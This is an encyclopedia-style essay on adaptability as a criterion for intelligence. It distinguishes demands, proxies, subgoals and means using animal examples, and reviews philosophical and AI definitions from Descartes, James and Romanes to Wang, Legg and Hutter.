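# Adaptability as a criterion for intelligence: fixed goals, built-in operations and changing environments

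## What can be fixed and what can change: demands, proxies, subgoals and means

Adaptability as a criterion for intelligence is the view that a system is intelligent only if it can adjust when its surroundings change. Psychologists built the idea into definitions of human intelligence early in the twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence later applied it to machines. The view is in tension with a common way of explaining intelligent behaviour in both fields, which is to specify a goal and a set of basic operations and work out how they lead to the right action. This raises the questions of whether a system can count as intelligent if its goal and operations never change, and whether a theory that treats them as fixed can describe an intelligent system.

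People who disagree about whether goals are fixed often mean different things by "goal". The word can refer to a body's need for energy, a liking for sweet tastes or a plan to reach a particular berry patch, and these change at different rates and for different reasons.

### The basic terms

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), the agent is the entity whose intelligence is in question, and the environment is the surroundings or problem it faces. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives perceptions back. A goal, in the loosest sense, is a state the agent acts to bring about or keep.

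Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents that don't understand language, such as dogs. They therefore used a reward, a signal that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, so its goal is fixed in a narrow sense. In a broad sense the goal is flexible, because anything may cause the reward, from winning a game to solving a puzzle. For example, a dog that works for treats always has the same goal in the narrow sense, but its goal in the broad sense changes with each new trick.

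Four narrower terms, demand, proxy, subgoal and means, remove most of the ambiguity. A demand is a condition that must keep holding if a system is to survive or count as successful, such as an animal's body having enough energy. A proxy is a signal that the system pursues or avoids because it has usually occurred when a demand was satisfied, such as sweetness for an animal that lives on berries. A subgoal is a state that the system seeks because it leads to something else it seeks, such as being at a berry patch. Means are the actions, routes and rules by which the system tries to get what it is after, such as the path the animal takes along a stream to reach the patch.

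A demand can be given an exact form. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) assign each regulated quantity in the body, such as glucose or temperature, a setpoint, its ideal value. The drive D is the distance between the body's present state H and its setpoints. If eating something changes the body by an amount K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

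r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal's energy setpoint is 100 units, its current level is 60, and a mouthful of berries supplies 10. If drive is the difference between the level and the setpoint, the mouthful reduces it from 40 to 30, and the reward is that reduction of 10. Past the setpoint, eating more berries increases the drive again. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) conclude more generally, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, that a bodily need works as a limit to stay within, because the quantities involved have lethal bounds. This does not fit well with the idea of an agent that maximises something without end.

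The animal cannot measure K while it chews, since digestion takes too long. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that it uses an estimate, K̂, based on taste and smell. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) list sweetness as a proxy for nutrition and argue that complex systems can hardly do without proxies. They give three reasons, all of which apply to an animal deciding whether to swallow: a system often cannot observe what matters directly, it cannot foresee every consequence of its actions, and it has to rank its options on a common scale to choose between them.

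Experiments that bypass the mouth show that demand and proxy are separate. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review of research on drives and incentives, describes studies in which rats could press a bar to send nutrients straight into their stomachs. In some, neither the nutrients nor the taste of saccharin, a sweetener without calories, was enough on its own to get the rats to press, but they learned to do so when the two came together. In other studies, rats did work for nutrients delivered to the stomach, but they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Keramati and Gutkin discuss a similar experiment on thirst, in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount to the stomach. However, they stopped drinking based on the total amount of water they had taken in, by whichever route.

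A subgoal leads to the goal behind it, while a proxy only tends to occur alongside what it stands for. The animal goes to the berry patch because the patch leads to sweet food. Sweetness is a proxy for energy because the two tend to occur in the same fruit. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) draws a related distinction between primary rewards, which evolution has hard-wired, and secondary rewards, which an animal acquires by learning that something predicts a primary one. The berry patch becomes attractive as a secondary reward.

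The final goal is what a system seeks for its own sake and not as a step to something else. It is not a fifth level below the other four, since it can coincide with one of them. A diabetic who eats a biscuit to raise her blood sugar is aiming at the demand itself. The berry-eater, as far as anyone can tell, wants something sweet, so its final goal is the proxy, and the need for energy explains why it evolved that goal. Hamidi and Deacon use a similar term, "terminal goal", for the survival and replication of the organism, and count the regulation of temperature or acidity as instrumental to it. Their term describes what the organism's activities are for, which can differ from what the organism wants.

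### Four changes to the animal's world

The levels come apart when something goes wrong.

| Change | What it breaks | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A rockfall blocks the path | Means | The patch still has berries |
| The patch dies | Subgoal | Sweet food, wherever it grows, still supplies energy |
| A sweet fruit without calories spreads | Proxy | The body still needs energy |
| The body comes to need something else, such as salt | Demand | Path, patch and sweetness still supply energy, which is no longer enough |

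With both the rockfall and the dead patch, the animal can find out that something has gone wrong. It either fails to arrive or arrives and tastes nothing sweet, and the missing sweetness is a sign it can use to try another path or another patch.

A sweet fruit without calories gives no such sign when eaten. In the worked example, the taste yields an estimate of 10 units, the fruit supplies none, and the animal registers a reward of 10 while its deficit stays at 40. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for an animal that gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoints. This equivalence holds only while the estimate from taste is unbiased. Once it is biased, better means only bring the animal to the wrong fruit sooner. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a study of evolution in artificial systems,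 reaches the more general result that when the target of evaluation is wrong, more search speeds up adaptation towards that target without correcting the error.

The African plant *Pentadiplandra brazzeana* bears such a fruit. It contains brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet to humans but supplies little energy. In *Potential arms race in the coevolution of primates and angiosperms*, Guevara, Veilleux and colleagues (2016) compared the gene for a sweet-taste receptor in 57 primates and other mammals, focusing on the two positions needed to taste brazzein. Most African primates have the version that detects brazzein, so they probably eat the fruit and spread its seeds for almost no energy in return. Western gorillas have mutations at both positions, and nobody has observed them eating the fruit. Guevara and colleagues suggest that the gorillas' taste changed in response to the false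 signal, but their tests found no statistical trace of selection on the gene in the gorilla line, so this remains a conjecture. Human activity produces similar mismatches. *Evolution of the polycrisis* gives the example of seabirds that cannot tell the cues of plastic from those of plankton.

A pure change of demand is harder to find. The nearest familiar case is sodium appetite, in which an animal short of sodium starts to seek out salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* fitted simulated agents to the behaviour of rodents in this condition. The agents also reproduced how the response to salt of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, strengthens as deprivation increases and weakens as the animal recovers. But the rodent's body needed sodium all along. Deprivation made that need more pressing, and the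 animal already had an appetite for salt that deprivation could trigger. An animal whose body came to need a substance that none of its senses could detect would be much worse off, since nothing in its experience would connect its decline with what it lacked.

### Adaptedness and adaptability

Before any of these changes, the berry-eater is doing well. It has adaptedness, a present fit between a system and its environment, however that fit came about. The fit is always to a particular environment. *Biology & Philosophy of Adaptation* quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's observation that spruces have an adaptedness to Canadian forests and palms do not. Adaptability is the capacity to restore or improve the fit after a change. A system can have a lot of adaptedness and little adaptability, or the reverse. Legg and Hutter accept this when they allow that another agent may outperform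 an intelligent one in any particular environment, especially while the intelligent one is still learning.

German cockroaches show how quickly adaptedness can be gained and lost. Exterminators put insecticide in bait that contained glucose, and several populations evolved an aversion to glucose. In the averse insects, glucose excites the neurons that respond to bitter substances, so they reject the bait. According to Nautilus' *The Acquired Tastes of Foodies and Cockroaches*, the aversion took about five years, or 25 cockroach generations, to evolve. Without the poison, ordinary insects have the advantage. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, started 48 caged populations with equal numbers of averse and ordinary insects and fed them on four poison-free diets. If the two types were equally fit,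 a quarter of the insects should have been of the pure ordinary type. After twelve months the share was significantly higher on all four diets, including plain rodent chow, which contains almost no glucose.

In the terms of the berry-eater example, the cockroach population changed a proxy, though no individual cockroach changed. The averse ones were born averse, and the others died. The population could adapt because its members varied and new generations replaced old ones, which allowed selection to work. Its adaptability is not evidence that any single cockroach is intelligent.

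### Four timescales of adjustment

Adjustment happens at several speeds. The fastest is feedback within an act, as when the berry-eater slips on a wet stone and shifts its weight. Learning within a lifetime is slower. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to counter it in advance. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Their setpoint had stayed the same throughout, but they had learned a new way of defending it, which pushed their temperature too high once conditions changed again.

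Development is slower and often hard to reverse. For example, an animal raised on tough food grows a heavier jaw than a sibling raised on soft food. Evolution works across generations. Biologists have tried to match each speed of environmental change to a process that can track it, and *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* reproduces one such scheme, by the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa. The match matters because a slow process cannot track a fast change. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change*, a paper on how animals choose where to live, notes that natural selection often cannot keep up with changes that humans cause. A population's survival may then depend on learning, except where an animal gets only one chance in its life cycle to respond and so has no earlier attempt to learn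 from.

The slower processes also shape the faster ones. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes them as nested, with learning on a longer timescale making learning on a shorter one more efficient. In the simulations of *How learning can change the course of evolution*, selection alone could keep up with slow changes in the environment. When the environment changed faster than the population could evolve, learning adjusted behaviour and selection improved the learning.

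Singh and colleagues built a small model of this division of labour. Their agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from one environment to the next. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the agent for its combinations of hunger and thirst, and let it learn its way around under each one. Every scheme that beat the best one based on fitness alone also treated thirst as worse than no thirst. Thirst prevents eating in every environment, so it is useful to build that into the reward, but the agent has to learn where the water is because its location changes.

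As a rough rule, means change through learning and proxies through evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly altering what agents find rewarding, and adds that the process need not settle, since agents that evolve together keep changing one another's circumstances. But some proxies are also retuned within a lifetime. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that people gradually learn to eat less of a flavour that comes with a lot of energy, and that hungry animals learn from the after-effects of eating to choose foods with significant energy in them. These adjustments apply to particular flavours, and the brazzein-tasting primates give little reason to think an animal could unlearn its liking for sweetness itself.

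### The argument in brief

The argument that fixed goals are incompatible with intelligence is that a theory that assumes fixed goals describes a system fitted to one set of conditions. Because conditions change, the argument goes, the theory misses what makes the system intelligent.

The theory's implications depend on which of the four levels "goal" refers to. If it refers to the path or the patch, the theory describes an animal that keeps walking into the rockfall or stays hungry among dead bushes. If it refers to sweetness, the animal can cope with both of those problems but fails with brazzein. If it refers to energy, the animal can revise its paths, its patches and even its tastes, and the only change it can't adapt to is one in what its body needs. The argument can therefore support at least three conclusions: that an intelligent system must be able to revise its means, that it must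 be able to revise its proxies, or that it must be able to revise its final goals. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

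## Adaptability as the mark of intelligence

The argument that fixed goals are incompatible with intelligence depends on the assumption that a system must be adaptable to be intelligent. Philosophers and psychologists have defended versions of this assumption since the seventeenth century, but they have not all had the same ability in mind. A system can have the ability to act suitably in a new situation, to find another way to the same end or to learn from experience without having the other two.

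### Early versions of the criterion

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a machine that looked and moved like a human from a real person. The first is whether it can arrange words into a fitting reply to whatever people say to it. The second is whether it can act suitably in all the situations that life presents. He expected a machine to do some things as well as a person or better, but to fail at others. Those failures would reveal that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

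Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful on any occasion, while a part of a machine needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough arrangements for every occasion in life. He judged animals in the same way. Many of them outdo people at one task but show no skill at others. He took this unevenness as evidence that they have no reason, since a clock also keeps time better than any person can.

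The weak premise in Descartes' argument is that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. A general-purpose computer can run any number of programs with one arrangement, and a machine that learns can rearrange itself. Language models now give fitting replies to almost anything, so machines can pass his language test. His more lasting idea is that breadth is better evidence of intelligence than excellence at a single task. But he did not require learning, so a being born with complete powers of reason would pass both of his tests immediately.

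The Victorian naturalist George Romanes treated learning as the criterion for mind in animals. In an extract from his book *Animal Intelligence*, titled *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, he asks whether an organism learns to make new adjustments, or changes old ones, as a result of its own experience. He did not accept purposeful-looking behaviour alone as evidence, because a reflex can produce it. If an injury cuts the connection between a man's brain and his legs, his feet still pull away when someone tickles them, although he feels nothing. Romanes explained that in a reflex, an inherited mechanism produces a particular movement in response to a particular stimulus. He argued that reflex cannot fully explain learning, because heredity cannot have provided in advance for changes to its own machinery during one animal's life.

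That last step is hasty, because heredity can supply a mechanism that learns, even though it cannot supply the results of learning in advance. The mechanism may be quite simple. The animals that learned to counter a daily injection of alcohol pass Romanes's test, since experience changed how they responded to the cue. But they learned a way of regulating body temperature, which Romanes would probably have classed with the beating of the heart, as an adjustment that involves no choice.

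William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), based his criterion of mind on how behaviour responds to obstacles. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo is drawn to Juliet as the filings are to the magnet, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, whereas a frog that needs air swims up until it meets the jar, then explores until it finds its way down and around the rim. Romeo and the frog can keep changing their path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet or not depending on accidents. James concluded that the mark of mind is pursuing future ends and choosing the means to reach them.

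A fixed goal is therefore compatible with intelligence on James's criterion. The criterion also requires one, because an observer can only recognise a change of route as a choice of means if the destination stays the same.

Romanes and James would disagree about some cases. In one experiment James described, a headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. If that foot has been amputated, the frog will often use the left one. In another experiment, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of frogs and found that they would often still escape from under a glass bell. Both kinds of frog change their means while keeping the same end, without having to learn anything. James reported that other writers saw intelligence in such behaviour, but he did not say whether they were right.

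A car's navigation system does something similar when it plans a new route around a closed road. It may do the same at the same junction tomorrow without having learned anything from today. Learning can also happen without a fixed goal. Someone who moves to another part of the country may pick up the local accent without wanting to. Experience has changed how she speaks, which satisfies Romanes's criterion, but she was not trying to achieve anything.

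Coelho Mollo's *Intelligent Behaviour* draws this distinction in modern terms. Flexible behaviour, such as that of James's frog, changes appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain. Adaptive behaviour, which Romanes was asking about, changes appropriately in light of the system's past dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is general and goal-directed, and is both flexible and adaptive often enough.

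### Persistence and plasticity

James relied on his readers to recognise an end when they saw one. In the twentieth century the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds or desires. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out the two marks he used, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Plasticity here is a property of behaviour, whereas the word more often means the capacity of a system's parts to undergo lasting change through experience. Richard Braithwaite had already analysed behavioural plasticity in 1947, and Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* still builds on his concept.

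Nagel's main example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. When someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, and together they restore the level. This behaviour is plastic and persistent, and involves no learning.

But a marble in a bowl has both marks too. It reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns if pushed away. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau considers several readings of this condition and finds that each fails. Requiring at least two independent variables rules out the marble but lets in a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces rules out the rubber band but lets in a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it.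 If the restoring forces must also work in coordination, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the blood.

Nagel finally proposed that the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbance and correction. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble in the bowl, because breaking the bowl also destroys the balance. He blames these failures on the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

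Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, raises a more basic doubt. Nagel and his opponents tested their definitions against cases they already felt sure about, and so assumed that goal-directedness is an objective property rather than something people project onto nature. Okasha also discusses an example that shows the limits of persistence and plasticity, Nagel's marks of goal-directedness. Some plankton move up and down in the water during the day in response to light. If experimenters change the light, the plankton change their depth, so by these marks their goal is a certain level of light. But the light is probably a proxy, and the behaviour benefits the plankton through something that goes with it, such as avoiding predators. Under an artificial lamp, the plankton would keep adjusting to the light wherever the predators were, so their behaviour would be just as persistent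 and plastic but would no longer protect them.

### Intelligence as adaptation

Modern definitions of intelligence centre on adaptation. Jean Piaget, who studied the development of children's thinking, called intelligence the most highly developed form of mental adaptation. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines it as the ability to adapt to environments, shape them and select them. After the rockfall, for example, the berry-eating animal adapts if it learns a new path, shapes its environment if it clears the rocks, and selects an environment if it moves to another valley. A definition that counted only adapting would rate someone who puts up with a bad job as more intelligent than someone who leaves it.

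The computer scientist Pei Wang wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover machines but exclude ordinary computer programs. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Knowledge is sufficient if the system already has a procedure that solves its problem perfectly, and resources are sufficient if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. An intelligent system normally lacks sufficient knowledge or resources. Its speed and memory are limited, and new tasks can arrive at any moment and be about anything. A program that sorts lists is not intelligent on this definition because it has sufficient knowledge for everything it does.

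Wang clarifies that adaptation takes place within the lifetime of a single system and depends on that system's own experience, much as Romanes required. Adaptation also refers to the attempt, not the result. A system uses its past experience to predict what will happen and adjusts accordingly. If the future differs from the past, the adjustment may make things worse, but it still counts as adaptive.

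This makes Wang's notion weaker than adaptability as the capacity to restore a lost fit. Its advantage is that bad luck does not make a system less intelligent. A farmer who plants earlier after ten years of early springs has adapted sensibly, even if the eleventh spring is late. But a gambler who changes his lottery numbers after every loss is also responding to experience, so something other than results has to separate sensible adjustments from foolish ones. Wang therefore judges adjustments by a relative standard of rationality, under which a system should do the best that its knowledge and resources allow. The gambler fails this standard because past draws give him no reason to prefer any number.

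For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. An instinctive system can work better in a stable environment because it is simpler and more efficient. So a system that performs better is not necessarily more intelligent by Wang's criterion.

Defining intelligence as adaptation has had considerable support. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which researchers and engineers rated nine definitions. Wang's, which is based on adaptation, came first, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. Chen nevertheless rejects adaptation as a definition, mainly because it is too broad. Bacteria adapt, some viruses can infect several host species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and high pressure. Birds migrate successfully,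 but partly by instinct. Chen also argues that adaptation concerns the present environment and so neglects planning for the future.

Most of these examples do not count against Wang. A tardigrade that survives freezing has adaptedness, a fit that evolution produced, and it need not change in response to its own experience. The same is true of the virus and the instinctive part of migration. Chen's remaining example, the jumping spider, is harder to dismiss because it varies its movements according to the type of prey, which is at least flexible. As for planning, Wang describes adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations, so adaptation already involves looking ahead. Chen proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This definition also involves prediction, but it brings back the requirement of success.

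Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, accepts Wang's definition but thinks "adaptation" needs qualifying, since even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. Thórisson would add that the agent or another party can put arbitrary constraints on how the adaptation proceeds. For example, an intelligent agent can wash the dishes without breaking them, or wash them before noon, and it can invent such constraints itself when its goals conflict. Thórisson also regards the ability to define, compare and change goals as a hallmark of general intelligence. These are mostly subgoals, which the agent forms as its needs and wishes change, so this does not require the agent to revise its ultimate goals.

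### Intelligence as success

The main rival view is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the field in 1988 as the study of methods for achieving goals when the available information is complex in certain ways. He later defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton defended that definition in a 2020 commentary on Wang. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they also turned this definition into a formula.

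Under these definitions, an agent doesn't have to learn as long as it succeeds. In practice, though, succeeding in "a wide range of environments" requires much of the same adaptability, because an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't rely on one routine. It has to find out and act accordingly. An agent therefore usually needs adaptability to score well under these definitions, whereas for Wang, adaptability is what intelligence consists of.

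The two views differ most clearly on resources. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which Wang discusses, considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This would take infinite computing power. Legg and Hutter do not count that against AIXI, because they think people do not normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. Wang disagrees, arguing that intelligence tests have explicit or implicit time limits and that few people consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem.

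Wang also explains why success can be a good guide to intelligence in people but a poor one in machines. People start life with roughly similar problem-solving abilities, so whoever solves more problems on an IQ test has probably learned better, and the test indirectly measures learning. Machines don't share a starting point, and an engineer can build one that does well on the test but can't learn anything else.

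Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, think Wang plays down success too much. They describe two kinds of intelligent system that his definition might miss. One is the "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup mechanisms that it is never at a loss. Their example is a bee, which can navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light when the sky is overcast, and a record of its own speed and direction. The other is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get food or clothes. They add that most people are Fragile Geniuses, since few of us could feed or shelter ourselves without the technology and knowledge of others. They therefore suggest that the definition should give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can perform.

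Both examples are less clear than they look. Landmarks differ from hive to hive, so a bee has to learn them, and it has insufficient knowledge until it does. The composer lacks breadth and adapts badly to the problem of getting dinner, but composing is itself work with insufficient knowledge, because no procedure tells anyone how to write a great symphony. Still, Crosby and Shevlin are right that skill matters to the ordinary notion of intelligence. If two composers learn equally readily and one has written far better music, most people would hesitate to call them equally intelligent.

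### Five test cases

Adaptability is necessary for intelligence if nothing can be intelligent without it, and sufficient if everything that has it is intelligent. The table applies James's criterion, the learning that Romanes and Wang require, and the success view to five cases that challenge either the claim that adaptability is necessary or the claim that it is sufficient.

| Case | Finds another way to the same end | Learns from its own experience | Succeeds in many environments |
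|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Natural selection | Has no end in view | Populations change, individuals need not | Produces organisms that do |
| Giant lookup table | Yes | Appears to, but the table never changes | Yes |
| Program that no longer learns | Yes, within limits | Not any more | Yes, until conditions change too much |
| Being that knows everything | Yes | Has nothing to learn | Yes |

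James quotes the German writer Liebmann, who argued that clockwork cannot notice that it is running too fast and try to correct its speed. A thermostat can do roughly this with temperature, and *Teleology* (Tugby, 2024) describes thermostats as arguably goal-directed. If someone opens a window, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer. But if the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps calling for heat, just as the filings keep pressing against the card.

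An engineer could fix that with a second heater and a rule to switch it on whenever the first one fails. The thermostat would then have another way to reach the same end, as the headless frog does with its left foot. Few people would call the thermostat intelligent, even if it also learned when the occupants usually come home and warmed the house in time. The second heater meets James's criterion and the learning meets Romanes's, so neither varying the means nor learning is enough by itself. Coelho Mollo's requirement of generality explains why, since the improved thermostat copes with only a couple of changes that its designer foresaw, in a single task. By that standard, adaptability comes in degrees, and a system needs a good deal of it, over a range of tasks, to count as intelligent.

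Natural selection adapts populations very well, and has produced eyes, wings and the glucose-averse cockroach. Wang does not count it as intelligence because the changes arise independently of experience, and later experience only determines which ones survive. Thórisson likewise contrasts evolution, which blindly generates variation, with thought, which applies reasoning to models built from experience.

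The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because individuals also learn by trying things more or less at random and keeping what works. James's frog explores restlessly before it finds the rim of the jar. It differs from the cockroaches because the same frog makes the attempts, fails and changes its behaviour. Thórisson's further point, that nobody can give evolution arbitrary goals, is true of selection in the wild but not of breeding or evolutionary computer programs, where people choose what to select for. The better reason for excluding natural selection is the requirement that a single system do the adapting. Whether that requirement excludes it depends partly on what counts as a system, since someone who treated the whole population as one system would have to say that it learns, slowly and through many deaths.

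In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that contains a sensible response to every possible input and looks up the right one. The machine would behave just like a person, but Block thought it clearly had no intelligence. Coelho Mollo describes this as an objection to all definitions of intelligence based on behaviour.

The table even appears to learn. Suppose a woman tells the machine her name and asks for it an hour later. The correct answer is in the table, under the entry for conversations in which someone gave that name. The machine has moved to another part of the table, but the table has not changed. An observer applying Romanes's test from outside would therefore pass the machine. Wang's definition excludes it because it has sufficient knowledge of everything and its ability never changes, but the observer would have to look inside the machine to discover this, since its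 behaviour does not reveal it.

Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out Block's machine and that intuitions about outlandish cases should count for little. The characterisation in *Intelligent Behaviour* is a working guide to actual and realistic systems, so it need not hold for a contrived one. A simple calculation shows how unrealistic the machine is. If a questioner chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, there would be 10⁸¹ possible conversations after 27 turns, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Thórisson makes a similar point about action, since even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interactions to work out beforehand. Block's machine is close to the one Descartes thought morally impossible, with a separate arrangement for every occasion. Because nobody can build it, any real system that behaves as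 well in as many situations must produce at least some of its responses by other means. Good behaviour over a wide enough range is therefore strong evidence of adaptability, though not proof.

Chen notes that most AI systems learn only during training, whereas people keep learning from their surroundings. Suppose a program has learned to solve hard problems in many fields, and its makers then stop it from learning anything more. The program is general, and it can still plan around obstacles and combine what it knows in new ways. It is therefore harder to dismiss than Coelho Mollo's examples of narrow expertise, the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, which choose rational moves in one game and can do nothing else.

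On Wang's definition, a system stops being intelligent when it stops adapting, which is hard to accept if it goes on solving the same problems equally well. A person with severe amnesia can be unable to form lasting new memories and still reason well about what is in front of her. Chen raises a related objection to definitions that identify intelligence with learning efficiency, such as François Chollet's. Children learn some things more readily than adults, so on such a definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up.

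The program can still change its means, so the case does not show that intelligence requires no adaptability at all. It also keeps track of what has happened within a task, or it could not plan around an obstacle it had just met. But it does not change in any lasting way. This may go unnoticed as long as the world resembles the one it learned about. If the world changes in ways that its existing knowledge cannot handle, the program will repeat its mistakes, while a system that had kept learning might correct them. Lasting learning therefore seems necessary for staying competent through such changes, but not for being intelligent at a given moment.

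A being that already knows everything is the Resilient Expert taken to its limit. It has a perfect answer to every problem and the resources to find it in time. On the success view it could hardly be more intelligent, but on Wang's view it is not intelligent at all, because it never works with insufficient knowledge. Wang's view therefore has the odd implication that a student who kept learning would become more intelligent only up to a point, and would lose her intelligence altogether when she learned the last fact.

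Wang could accept this. If intelligence is a way of coping with ignorance, a being with no ignorance has no use for it, and what it has instead should be called something else. But Wang defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt, and a capacity can exist without being used, as a swimmer's does on dry land. If the being would work out an answer when it lacked one, it is adaptable and has never needed to be. If it would be helpless, it is much closer to Block's table, which has a vast store of answers and no way of producing new ones. The being would ordinarily behave the same way in either case, so an observer could only tell the difference by giving it a problem while withholding some of what it knows.

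## Theories of competence and the argument that they fail when conditions change

Theories of competence are common in linguistics, psychology and artificial intelligence. They describe what a system must know or compute to succeed at a task, but not how it learns this or carries it out. Theorists usually base them on the conditions in which the system normally succeeds. Critics object that conditions change, and that a system's intelligence lies in how it copes when they do. Two systems can behave identically in ordinary conditions and differ only when something unusual happens, so a theory based on ordinary conditions can miss the difference between them.

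### What a theory of competence holds constant

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the state of a person who knows a language, from performance, which is how she actually speaks and understands it. Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, describes two readings of the distinction. On the common reading, competence is an idealised ability that a speaker would show if she had unlimited memory, time and computing power. On the reading closer to Chomsky's own view, it is a real state of knowledge that she draws on when she speaks. On both readings, someone who loses track of a long sentence has made an error of performance and still knows the grammar. A linguist can therefore describe the grammar without modelling tiredness or slips of the tongue.

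The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar separation in his work on vision. His computational level describes what a system computes and why, but not the procedure it follows or the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, adds up prices. Addition is the right operation because of how shops work, since an empty basket should cost nothing and the total should not depend on the order in which items are rung up. This explanation applies whether the register uses gears or a chip. But if the shop starts giving away every third item, the register will overcharge even if it adds correctly.

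Kirsh borrows the term "the knowledge level" from the AI researcher Allen Newell for descriptions of a system in terms of what it knows. At this level, a theorist explains an agent's actions by its goals and knowledge, assuming that it chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals. If the berry-eating animal wants berries and knows that the path along the stream leads to them, the theorist predicts that it will take the path. To predict this, the theorist needs no information about the animal's brain but must know what the animal wants.

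The psychologist John Anderson turned this way of thinking into a procedure called rational analysis. Berg-Cross (2004), in *Developing Rational-Empirical Views of Intelligent Adaptive Behavior*, lists its six steps. The researcher specifies the system's goals, models the environment the system has adapted to, and makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits. The researcher then derives the best possible behaviour from these, compares it with the data, and repeats the process to refine the theory.

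Suppose the berry-eater knows two patches and its goal is to gain energy as fast as possible. A trip to the near patch takes 10 minutes and yields 20 units of energy, or 2 per minute. A trip to the far patch takes 20 minutes and yields 60 units, or 3 per minute. The best behaviour is to go to the far patch, and a researcher who saw the animal go there every morning would see this as support for the theory.

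Suppose a rockfall doubles the length of the far trip. The far patch then supplies only 1.5 units per minute, so the near one is better. The researcher can redo the calculation in seconds, but the animal may not adjust so easily. The last of Anderson's steps revises the researcher's theory, but no step describes how the animal revises its habits. The animal might switch patches the next day or keep taking the long detour for the rest of its life. Before the rockfall, the theory would fit either kind of animal equally well.

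### What the theory depends on

AI researchers have often assumed that they can study what a system knows separately from its body and its learning. Kirsh (1991) examines the arguments for and against this assumption in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*. He points out that a theory of what a creature must know is adequate only relative to the creature's domain, what it can perceive, what it can do, and its goals. A change in any of these can make the theory inadequate.

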